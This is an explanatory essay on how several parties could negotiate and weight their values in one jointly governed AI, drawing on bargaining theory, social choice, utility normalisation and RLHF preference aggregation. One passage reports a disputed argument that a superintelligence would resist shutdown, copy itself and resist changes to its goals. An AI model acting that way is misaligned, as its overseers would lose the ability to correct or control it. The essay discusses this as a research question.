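# Combining the values of several people in the goals of one powerful AI

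## The problem of giving one AI the goals of several people

Several people, companies or states may one day jointly own or govern a powerful AI system while wanting different things from it. Before they switch it on, they have to decide whose aims it will pursue and how much each aim counts when aims conflict. Economists have long studied much of this problem. Bargaining theory studies how people with partly opposed interests reach agreements, and social choice theory studies how to combine many individual preferences into one group decision.

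A *party* to the agreement is any person, company or state with a say in what the joint AI will pursue. The AI's *goal system* is whatever determines what it pursues. This could be a mathematical formula, a written document, or a procedure for deciding disputed cases as they arise.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a problem facing two or more "principals", the economists' word for those who delegate a task. The principals are considering building or buying an agent that will act for all of them, and they need to know how much it will favour each one. The paper's examples are a family with a team of domestic robots and several nations with a common security system.

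People have usually delegated work to someone who already had aims of their own. An employer looks for wages and rules that will make the worker willing to do the job. As Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?*, the designers of an AI face the more basic question of what aims to give it. They distinguish *direct alignment*, where the system pursues the goals of whoever operates it, from *social alignment*, where it pursues the goals of society at large. A jointly owned AI fits neither description well, because it has several operators who disagree and who together are only part of society.

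The parties could skip the negotiation by giving the AI only the values that everybody shares, but according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), there are almost none. People value conflicting things, and the words they all accept, such as "justice" or "welfare", are too general to determine what an AI should do. Korinek and Balwit are somewhat more hopeful. Members of a society may agree that option A is better than both B and C even if they cannot agree on how to rank B against C, and an AI could at least respect the part they agree on. That would probably rule out many disasters, but it would not help two parties who have different plans for the same piece of land, because the AI would need a ranking of the options they disagree about.

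### Why build one AI and not one each

Each party could build its own system, but Critch and Russell think this may turn out much worse for everyone. If two nations cannot agree on what a shared system should do, both may find separate systems more attractive. They may then race to build ever more powerful military AI, leaving each less time to make its own system safe. Critch's main stated motive for the research is to avert such a race. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) argues that there is no point in asking what values a joint AI ought to serve unless the parties prefer it to their alternatives, because otherwise nobody will build it. Slow or complicated bargaining makes the parties more likely to abandon the joint project.

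*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race: a rival may overtake you, the race may set off a war, and humans may lose control of the AI. Loss of control matters most to the case for sharing, because every party would lose, including the one that came first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch was a research fellow, made this argument when it announced his result. On this view, whose values a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) serves matters much less than whether it serves anyone's. Someone who finds that convincing should accept quite poor terms in a joint project. But MIRI also acknowledged that developers hold very different views on how hard it is to make an AI pursue the intended goals. A developer who thinks it is easy has much less reason to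 share, so the terms have to be attractive even to a developer who isn't worried about losing control.

Money is another reason for countries to share an AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of countries outside the two leading AI powers, citing CERN (the European particle physics laboratory) and Airbus as precedents. It puts expected spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at over $300 billion for American companies and nearly $100 billion for China. For a country that cannot afford to spend nearly that much, the only realistic alternative to a shared AI may be to use one that someone else owns.

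Countries can develop AI together without giving it a single shared goal. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States and China merge two of their most successful laboratories, train one base model, and then make two versions of it, each tuned to the values of one country. Copying software costs almost nothing, so both sides can have the best model at once. This removes a large part of the negotiation, but the plan also requires the two countries to split the computing power that runs the models roughly equally. Nobody can copy computing power, land, or energy, so if two separately tuned AIs have uses for the same land, their owners would still have to bargain over who gets how much.

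### Why the choice is hard to undo

Courts can release a party to an ordinary contract from terms that are grossly unfair, or that it accepted under threat or by mistake. Great powers have no such court above them. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, treats this as a central difficulty for deals that people might strike before very powerful AI arrives.

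The AI itself may also be an obstacle to changing its goals later. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off, since that would thwart almost any aim it had, and that it could easily spread copies of itself. The same reasoning seems to apply to changes to its goals, because an AI that aims to create gardens will create fewer of them if someone rewrites it to create libraries. How likely this is remains in dispute, and superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility. But an agreement can become hard to change even if the AI does not resist. If the parties keep full control and can amend the goals only if all agree, anyone who does well under the current terms has a strong reason to refuse.

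The size of the stakes also matters. Someone who signs a bad lease can recover by working for a few years. Forethought worries about a time when people can no longer easily earn back lost wealth by working, which would make bad early decisions "practically unrecoverable". A party that has signed away its share of what the AI will control may have nothing left to offer in exchange for better terms.

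Some agreements are possible only while the parties are equally ignorant of how things will turn out, which weakens this argument for waiting. No insurer will cover lightning damage that has already happened. Similarly, Forethought suggests that two rival powers may agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise come to dominate. Once one has pulled ahead, it has little reason to agree.

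### The basic terms

The distinction between judging a decision *ex ante* (before an uncertainty is resolved) and *ex post* (afterwards) matters throughout this subject. Buying house insurance can be sensible ex ante but a waste of money ex post if there is no fire that year.

A *utility function* is a set of numbers that represent how strongly a party prefers one outcome, or one gamble over outcomes, to another. If a café customer ranks coffee first, juice second and tea third, that ranking doesn't determine whether she would take a juice over a coin toss between coffee and tea. If her numbers are 10 for coffee, 6 for juice and 0 for tea, she will take the juice, because the coin toss averages only 5.

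A *weight* is the number that multiplies a party's utility before the utilities go into a sum. Two flatmates who choose a film by adding up their scores out of ten, but count one flatmate's score twice because it is her birthday, have given her a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1. For two parties A and B, an AI that follows such a rule picks whatever makes

$$w_A U_A + w_B U_B$$

as large as possible, where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the parties' utilities and $w_A$ and $w_B$ their weights. Critch and Russell start from this formula, though they go on to prove that the weights should shift over time if the parties hold different beliefs.

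A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. For example, two children make a Pareto improvement when they swap an apple for a pear because each prefers the other's fruit. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no such change is available. Parties have good reason to insist on a Pareto-optimal option, since otherwise at least one of them could have done better without making anyone else worse off. But this is a weak requirement, because even an agreement that gives one party everything can be Pareto-optimal, since any change would take something away from that party.

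Describing an AI's values in prose, as developers now often do, may not avoid the problem of how to weight them. Constitutional AI, for instance, encodes values as written principles. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system with written principles still has to decide, case by case, which principle takes priority, and that the principles do not contain the answer. Keeping the objectives separate and listing all the Pareto-optimal options does not solve the problem either, because the system must eventually act on one of them. It then either weights the objectives implicitly, breaks the tie arbitrarily, or asks a human every time.

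### How well the numbers fit people and machines

People's preferences do not fit neatly into utility functions. A utility function can represent a person's preferences over gambles only if they meet several conditions, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists the standard ones. The person must be able to compare any two gambles. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C (transitivity). And a choice between two gambles must depend only on where they differ. Korinek and Balwit observe that people track several values at once, with tensions between them that change over time, so their behaviour may fit no utility function. A utility function also cannot capture some firm preferences, such as those of a person who always puts safety first and lets comfort decide only between equally safe options. Economists call these preferences lexicographic. A state or company whose members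 disagree probably fits a utility function even less well than any one of them does.

The evidence is mixed on whether present AI systems have consistent preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to some of the choices of seven language models (AI systems that work with text) and predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 94.4%. The models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored between 0.957 and 1.000 for transitivity, where 1 is perfect. But none of the five models in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) ranked moral principles consistently across all 12 sets of test cases, which differed in severity and order of presentation. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found inconsistencies in every model and dataset tested that independent random noise around a single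 ranking cannot explain.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A utility function can predict most of a model's choices and still miss a pattern in the rest, which a stricter statistical test will pick up. A ranking that fits one fixed list of outcomes may also fail when the details change. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested this by varying the statements put to the models step by step, and found the models less coherent than earlier work had claimed. Predicting a model's stated choices well also does not show that the model has a goal. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour. So we cannot assume that a present-day system contains a formula into which the parties could write the weights given to their values.

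Assuming that each party has clear, numerical preferences is a simplification, but a useful one. It lets the parties measure how much the AI favours Ben and check whether another agreement would have been better for both. It also shows whether agreement is difficult even without confusion about what each party wants. If two parties with perfectly clear preferences struggle to find terms they can both accept, real parties should expect the same difficulty, made worse by their unclear preferences. However, a rule that works under this assumption may still fail for people who cannot say what they want.

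### Ada and Ben

Ada and Ben are about to build an AI together. Ada cares only about gardens, and Ben cares only about libraries. The AI will control 100 units of resources and can turn each unit into either 3 gardens or 1 library. Ada values every additional garden equally, and Ben values every additional library equally, so the three-hundredth garden means as much to Ada as the first. This is a strong assumption, because it makes Ada indifferent between a guaranteed 150 gardens and a coin toss between 300 gardens and none, and few real people would be.

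If $x$ units go to gardens, Ada gets $3x$ gardens and Ben gets $100 - x$ libraries. The results range from 300 gardens and no libraries to 100 libraries and no gardens, and an even split yields 150 gardens and 50 libraries. As long as the AI wastes nothing, every division is Pareto-optimal, because Ada can gain three gardens only if Ben loses a library. Ada and Ben therefore can't use Pareto optimality to choose a division. Counting gardens and libraries doesn't help either, because the counts don't measure whether three gardens matter more to Ada than one library does to Ben.

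Ada and Ben know the numbers in the example, but parties who sign before the AI exists do not. They don't know the AI's *efficiency* at each goal, meaning how much of what a party wants it can produce from one unit of resources. A unit may turn out to make 1 garden, or 30. They also don't know its *capability*, meaning how much it can achieve in total, which the example represents by the resources it comes to control. The 100 units may turn out to be 10, or 10,000. The parties may also make different predictions. If Ada is sure that the AI will be superb at gardens and Ben is sure that it will be hopeless at them, they can read the same contract and disagree about how much it gives each of them.

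## Settling who has a say and what each would get without a deal

The example assumes that Ada and Ben are the only parties. In a real project, somebody has to decide whose values to include and how much influence each person will have. Writers give two main answers. Some expect influence to follow power, and others want everyone to have an equal say.

### Influence according to power

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that the terms of real compromises depend on how much power each party has. Suppose two groups are racing to build the first AI with human-level general intelligence, and the winner will control everything. A group with an 80% chance of winning won't sign a deal that it likes less than an 80% chance of total victory, because it would do better to keep racing. If losing is worth 0 to the group and winning is worth 100, it will insist on a deal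 worth at least 80. In general, a party won't voluntarily accept a deal that is worse for it than its *no-deal outcome*, which is what it expects to get if there is no agreement. Bargaining theorists call this the disagreement point.

In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. If the two sides are equally likely to win the race, each has an expected value of 50. The ecologists may care more about species diversity and large, majestic animals than about the number of insects. The welfarists could therefore offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every kind. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this deal at about 60, so both would prefer it to the race.

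Uneven odds change which deals both sides would accept. Tomasik also considers an 80–20 race in the ecologists' favour, where the best available deals give the ecologists 100 minus one hundredth of the square of what the welfarists get. The welfarists could then get anything from 20, which leaves the ecologists with 96, to about 45, which leaves them with 80. The best equal deal would give each side about 62, and the ecologists would turn it down because they expect 80 without a deal.

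Tomasik sees no way around this, though he doesn't claim it is fair. He also warns against measuring power only by what a group has today. A small movement that expects to grow may be right to reject an early offer, but it may also regret it. Groupon, for example, turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its stock market value was less than that.

### An equal say for everyone

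The best-known proposal for equal influence, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), suggests that a superintelligence should do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, specifies that every living human gets equal weight.

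Yudkowsky defends giving everyone an equal vote by imagining a man called Dennis, who thinks he should own the world. Other people would advise a programmer to ignore Dennis. They can't recommend themselves instead, because the programmer will delete the adviser's name from any advice, so they have to recommend a general rule. Yudkowsky thinks the people who write the AI should follow such a rule too, and deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He also rejects giving wiser people more votes, because whoever defined wisdom would then be choosing the winners.

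There is also a practical argument for equality. Yudkowsky wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting rules, and "everyone now alive" is a simple criterion that many people might accept. Democracies already apply a similar principle. As Forethought notes, most ban the sale of votes on the grounds that political influence should not depend on wealth.

A reader's comment on the Arbital page challenges the practical argument. People could instead propose equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, equal weight for every creature with preferences, or weight according to present influence, and it isn't obvious that they would all settle on living humans. Equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. The commenter argues that if the aim is to prevent conflict, it would be more natural to give each person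 enough influence that they have no reason to leave the project. This is very close to Tomasik's condition.

Giving everyone an equal say can also leave minorities unprotected. Yudkowsky concedes that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and that his proposal does not rule this out. Arbital's partial answer is to count how strongly people want something, so that a few people who care a lot can outweigh many who hardly care. But this fails if the majority also cares a lot. Arbital therefore adds a yes-or-no vote on the result by the project's contributors, weighted by their contributions, which gives the builders a veto even in this egalitarian scheme.

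It is also hard to decide which units should get an equal say. If Ada's sister joins the project and also wants gardens, an equal say for each person gives the gardeners two votes out of three, while an equal say for each goal leaves them with half. States with very different populations would have the same dispute.

### Those who are affected but absent

Future people, animals and outsiders cannot race to build an AI or refuse to sign a contract. If influence depends on power, they have no influence of their own. Giving all living humans an equal say would include outsiders but still exclude animals and future people.

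Part of Arbital's case for leaving out animals is that they cannot withdraw support from the project, and that people who care about them can use their own influence to protect them. Yet Arbital includes young children and isolated tribes, who have no power either, because ignoring them would be unfair and because they will live in the future the AI shapes. Future people will live in it too, so the second reason seems to apply equally to them.

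People who are absent may get some protection from others who care about them. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that people with different moral views each think make the world better. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) applies this idea to digital beings. If most people care little about digital beings' welfare, and improving it takes few resources, a minority that does care could trade for large improvements.

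Sharing power more widely may help further. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values using a galaxy privately a thousand times as much as using it for something everyone values a little, such as creating flourishing civilisations. Acting alone, everyone chooses the private use. If they all switch together, each gives up one galaxy of private use and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which leaves everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards. A single owner of everything would never switch. People could fund help for distant poor people or an end to factory farming in the same way.

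This depends on people paying for the shared good, when each would prefer to let the others pay. Forethought expects that getting them to pay would probably take taxation. It also admits that for some plausible preferences, sharing power more widely would not increase spending on shared goods and could reduce it. The argument also gives no protection to those whom no party cares about. If Ada and Ben are both indifferent to the people already living on the land, only a limit imposed from outside, such as a law, will protect them.

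### When a deal is better than a race

Suppose Ada and Ben race instead of agreeing, and each has an even chance of winning all 100 units. On average, Ada can expect 150 gardens and Ben 50 libraries, the same as they would get from an equal split. Since neither minds a gamble, a deal helps them only by avoiding the losses from racing. Tomasik accepts this point for similar cases. If the race would use up 10 units, avoiding it gains Ada 15 gardens and Ben 5 libraries on average. The losses may still be very large if racing risks war or losing control of the AI.

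Diminishing returns create a further gain. Suppose that Ada's utility is the square root of the number of gardens, so each extra garden matters less to her than the one before. She then values the even gamble on 300 gardens the same as a guaranteed 75, which takes 25 units. If Ben feels the same way about libraries, he will also settle for 25 units. That leaves half of the resources for them to share. The deal removes an uncertainty that both of them dislike, as insurance does.

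Both parties can also gain by dividing resources that suit different uses, even if returns are constant. Say that 50 of the units are fertile soil, each good for 5 gardens or half a library, and the other 50 are building stone, each good for 1 garden or 1.5 libraries. The winner of a race still gets 300 gardens or 100 libraries. But if Ada takes all the soil and Ben takes all the stone, she gets 250 gardens and he gets 75 libraries, more than the 150 and 50 they would expect from racing. A single resource can also sometimes serve both parties, as when a library has a garden on its roof.

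Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such overlaps will be common if each party values every additional unit equally and has a very particular idea of how best to use it. Similar values don't necessarily help, since two people who both care about worship but follow different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

Some parties would rather gamble on getting everything than accept a share. Tomasik imagines an agent who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter gives this agent a quarter of the maximum value, while a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth half the maximum. The agent would need about 71% of the matter to give up the gamble. If the other party values matter linearly, it will insist on 50%, and no division can satisfy both. They could still avoid a wasteful race by agreeing to toss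 a coin for everything, provided that the loser would accept the result. Tomasik thinks that agents of this type are rare.

### Two great powers

Forethought's paper on early agreements gives an example in which both sides gain a great deal from a deal. In the example, the United States and China each have an even chance of dominating the other through advanced AI. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Both have logarithmic utility, which means that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. On this scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and a single unit is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times that guaranteed amount.

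An even split is worth about 3.7 to each country. A country with a 90% chance of winning values the race at 3.6, so it would still prefer the split. Forethought finds that both countries prefer an even split to the race if each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning.

The gain from a deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clear. The surplus in this table is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets just enough to give up the race.

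| Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's minimum | Rival's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The odds could also move back towards even, but waiting still reduces the surplus on average. Suppose the favourite has a 90% chance today, and news tomorrow is equally likely to move this to 85% or 95%. A move to 85% would raise the surplus by about 1,470 units, while a move to 95% would reduce it by about 2,330. Forethought proves that the expected surplus never grows with time if both sides agree on the odds and revise them rationally. The favourite has some reason to hold out, because its minimum rises on average. However, the weaker side can offer it a larger share now, which would leave both better off than waiting.

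These results depend heavily on logarithmic utility. If both countries valued every additional unit equally, an even race would be worth about 5,000 units to each, and the even split would gain them nothing. It isn't clear which assumption fits better. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that very rich people may turn to whichever of their desires are slowest to be satisfied, and states that control vast resources might do the same.

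This also affects the dispute between power and equality. Each side's power sets the minimum it will accept, but when both sides dislike the gamble, many splits meet both minimums. A favourite with a 90% chance of winning could agree to anything from about 40% of the resources to nearly all of them. That range includes an equal split, though the favourite may well bargain for more. But if Ada has an 80% chance of winning and doesn't mind gambling, she expects 240 gardens from a race and will refuse an equal split that gives her 150.

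### Changing the no-deal outcome with threats

A party can improve its position by making the no-deal outcome worse for someone else. Suppose that in the original even race, Ben threatens to salt the land if there is no agreement, so that Ada could make only 120 gardens even if she won. Her expected result falls from 150 gardens to 60, and 60 gardens take 20 units to produce. Ben still expects 50 libraries, which take 50 units. If they divide the remaining 30 units equally, Ada ends up with 105 gardens and Ben with 65 libraries, so he gains 15 libraries without carrying out his threat.

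Ben's threat to salt the land works only if Ada believes it, and she has some reason to doubt it, because salting the land would not get him any more libraries. He therefore needs a way to commit in advance to carrying it out, and Ada may respond with a threat of her own. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations like this, in which the threats help determine the agreement.

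With three or more parties, some of them can also threaten to leave together. Ray and Vohra (2024) treat this threat separately from the no-deal outcome. If Ada and Ben can build an AI without the third partner, the agreement has to give them enough to make them stay, but everyone's gains are still measured from the no-deal outcome.

People who care about others are especially easy to threaten. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat large numbers of animals. This weakens the hope that a caring minority will protect those who are absent, because other parties can extract concessions from the minority by threatening those it cares about.

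The parties could try to prevent this by ignoring threats and measuring gains from an agreed hypothetical outcome, but a hypothetical that looks fair can still reward people who want to do harm. One proposal for bargaining between moral views starts from a lottery in which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and any other dictator would create a heaven. If the other 99% value heaven at 1 and hell at −100, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to them, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. They would do better to hand over every resource in return for a promise of no harm. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this flaw, and in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that it was more than enough reason to reject the lottery as a starting point.

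## Learning what each party values and putting it on one scale

If the AI maximizes the sum of Ada's and Ben's utilities, what it builds can depend on the units in which each utility is measured. Suppose Ada's utility is the number of gardens and Ben's is the number of libraries, and the AI has 100 units of resources, each of which can make three gardens or one library. If $x$ units go to gardens, the total is $3x + (100 - x) = 100 + 2x$. This is largest when $x$ is 100, so the AI builds only gardens. If Ben instead counts shelves, with ten to a library, his preferences don't change, but the total becomes $3x + 10(100 - x) = 1000 - 7x$. This is largest when $x$ is 0, so the AI builds only libraries.

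A utility function records which gambles a party would accept. Multiplying all its numbers by ten changes none of those choices, so the unit is arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of Alice, who prefers coffee to tea, and Bob, who prefers beer to vodka. The claim that Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's is meaningless given only their utility functions. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons.

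The result swings from one extreme to the other because Ada and Ben each value every extra garden or library as much as the last. If their utilities were the square roots of what they get, the plain sum would give Ada 75 units, and counting shelves would cut her share to about 23. The swing would be smaller, but Ben would still roughly triple his share by changing his unit of measurement.

### Ways to set a common scale

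The simplest repair is to give each party's best outcome the value 1 and its worst the value 0, which economists call the zero-one rule. Ada's best outcome is 300 gardens and Ben's is 100 libraries, so one library now counts as much as three gardens. One library also takes the same resources as three gardens, so every division of the resources has a total value of 1. The rule treats the two parties alike, but it doesn't determine which division the AI should choose.

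Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that the zero-one rule depends only on the two extremes. Most of their paper is about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, though they think their arguments also apply to disagreements between people. In one example, Sophie has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a version of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. The zero-one rule treats a lie under the first theory as being as bad as that outcome under the second. Under the rule, Sophie should therefore refuse to lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. A party that sorts almost everything into "fine" and "unacceptable" would get the same advantage over a party with more graded preferences.

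They prefer to equalise the *variance* of each party's utilities, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A party that values every outcome equally has no influence on the total, and it gains influence as its utilities move away from that flat pattern. We could give everyone an equal say by letting each party move the same distance from flat. If we measure that distance in a straight line, this means giving each party the same variance. But a different measure of distance leads back to the zero-one rule, and they admit that the straight-line measure is not obviously the right one.

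Their second argument is based on voting power, measured by how much a decision improves, by a party's own standards, when that party gets slightly more weight. Only equal variance makes this improvement the same for everyone. This is a decent argument for equal influence, but the parties may not want equal influence. If Ben would be heartbroken to lose his libraries and Ada mildly disappointed to lose her gardens, both of these rules ignore the difference.

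The parties could instead judge the strength of their preferences directly. People often do this, as when a bus passenger gives up her seat to someone on crutches. Ada and Ben might ask someone they both trust to decide how many gardens matter as much as one library. But the AI can make three gardens or one library from each unit, so any answer above three gives everything to Ben and any answer below three gives it all to Ada. The judge would in effect choose who gets everything, and I doubt both parties would accept an answer close to three.

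A reader's comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post about the same family of methods, suggests making a dollar worth the same to everyone. For Ada and Ben, one unit of resources would be worth the same to both, which again leaves all divisions tied (and requires them to know how efficient the AI will be). The commenter then noticed that this method can make poor people poorer. Someone with very little usually gains a lot from one more dollar, so scaling that gain down to the common value reduces their weight. They then get even less, and their weight falls again. With logarithmic utility, this can continue until they have nothing.

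### Who gains from a longer list of outcomes

Both the zero-one rule and equal variance depend on which outcomes the parties list. The table starts with three outcomes: 300 gardens, 100 libraries, or nothing built. It shows how many gardens count as much as one library under each rule, and which party therefore gets all the resources.

| Outcomes on the list | Zero-one rule | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|
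| The three outcomes | 3.0 (tie) | 3.0 (tie) |
| The three, plus paving over 300 existing gardens | 6.0 (Ben) | 4.9 (Ben) |
| The three, plus demolishing 100 existing libraries | 1.5 (Ada) | 1.8 (Ada) |
| The three, with the 300 gardens listed twice | 3.0 (tie) | 3.5 (Ben) |

Adding the option of paving over the existing gardens doubles the gap between Ada's best and worst outcomes, even though nobody wants it. Under the zero-one rule, each garden then counts half as much, and Ben wins everything. In general, a party gains from adding outcomes that it hardly cares about but the other party loves or dreads.

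The last row needs no disaster. Ben just lists the 300 gardens twice, once with green gates and once with red ones, though neither party cares about the colour. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proves that such duplicates never affect the zero-one rule but can affect equal variance. The post calls a closely related failure "a big worry", since almost any outcome can be split by an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal.

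Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid this by weighting outcomes according to how likely the decision-maker thought they were before seeing any evidence. They concede that the method would be hard to use in practice, and two parties would also have to agree on these probabilities. The paper's aim is to establish which decision would be correct, which is reasonable for philosophers, but Ada and Ben need something they can calculate.

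They could limit the list to things the AI can do. This would exclude fantasies, but a powerful AI could pave over 300 gardens, and the more it can do, the longer the list becomes. They could also make a new list for each decision, but then Ada's opinion about the colour of a fence could count as much as Ben's opinion about whether to build any libraries. Separate lists can also lead to circular choices, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

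I think the zero-one rule is safer to put in a contract than equal variance, because its flaws are easier to see. The parties can argue about two extreme outcomes each, rather than about every item on the list and how much it counts.

### Parties that exaggerate

So far we have assumed that Ada and Ben tell the truth about what they want. In a plain sum, either could gain by multiplying all their numbers by a thousand. The zero-one rule prevents this, but they can still lie about how much they value the outcomes between their worst and their best.

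Suppose an architect draws up three plans, some of which include libraries with roof gardens. The totals below use the zero-one rule, with building nothing as the worst outcome for both parties.

| Plan | Ada | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly gardens | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Only libraries | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If both are honest, they build the mixed plan. But if Ada claims that the mixed plan is worth only 0.4 to her, its total falls to 1.1, and her favourite, the garden plan, wins. Ben can respond by claiming that the garden plan is worth nothing to him, which puts the mixed plan back on top. By this point we can learn very little from their numbers about what they want.

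A rule is *strategyproof* if no party can do better by lying. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies when voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win. In that case, the only strategyproof voting rule that does not use chance is a dictatorship, which always picks the same voter's favourite. A majority vote between two fixed options is also strategyproof, but Ada and Ben would have to leave every compromise off the ballot.

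*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the AI is trained to produce outputs that the program scores highly. The paper shows that with one recent method for combining different people's preferences, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, really cares about.

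Making the method strategyproof can also lower total welfare. In the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total, where $k$ is the number of raters.

The paper's remedy uses medians. Suppose three partners want 20, 40 and 90 units to go to gardens. The average is 50, and the third partner can raise it to about 53 by asking for 100. The median stays at 40 however much the third partner exaggerates. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each rater's values separately, take the median for each feature, and allow for errors in the estimates by choosing the option with the best worst case. Under their assumptions, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons, and the result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

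One of these assumptions is that the AI can adjust each feature independently. This fails for Ada and Ben, because the amount of land is fixed and every extra garden means fewer libraries. With only two parties, there is also no middle voter. The method looks much more useful for thousands of people rating a chatbot than for two companies dividing computing power.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI agents, has suggested giving each party an AI "lawyer" to represent it in the bargaining. The parties would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and a naive party would do as well as a cunning one. But the lawyers would have the same reasons to lie to each other as their clients had. Ada's lawyer could claim that she would rather have no deal than accept fewer than 200 gardens, and if Ben's lawyer makes a similar claim, no agreement may seem possible. Kosoy accepted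 that the idea wasn't very satisfactory. She also raised the possibility of using reliable lie detectors, or of learning people's values from behaviour that predates the AI, when nobody had a reason to fake it. The second seems more promising for individuals than for states, because states have long had other reasons to bluff each other.

### Asking the public

AI companies have tried to find out what large groups want from a model. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans help choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as roughly representative of American adults by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform for public discussion, to vote on proposed rules or add their own.

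The organisers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of written principles, and Anthropic trained a model to follow it. Anthropic's announcement, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports that the public agreed with parts of the company's in-house constitution but had different preferences in other areas. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, found that the publicly guided model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on other tasks. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that written principles also make democratic oversight easier, because people can read the rules a model is supposed to follow.

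For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response to the disagreements. Before this survey, OpenAI had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

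These projects show that a company can collect public views and use them to change a model. They provide less evidence about how to settle a serious conflict, because most people can agree that a chatbot should be honest, and nobody loses land or money as a result. The companies also kept control of the process, and OpenAI decided which changes to adopt. A vote for or against a rule also doesn't measure how much the voter cares about it.

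### What happens when training pools everyone's ratings

RLHF usually pools many people's ratings and treats them as the opinions of one slightly inconsistent person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard training then ranks the options by a version of the *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

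Their example is a chatbot that advises American high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grants adds 3.2 points on average, but users prefer the answer without them in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

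The Borda count tends to give too little weight to very strong preferences. This hurts the poorer students, but it can also be useful because it limits the influence of fanatics. When disagreement among the raters is spread the same way across all options, the Borda count and average utility produce the same ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

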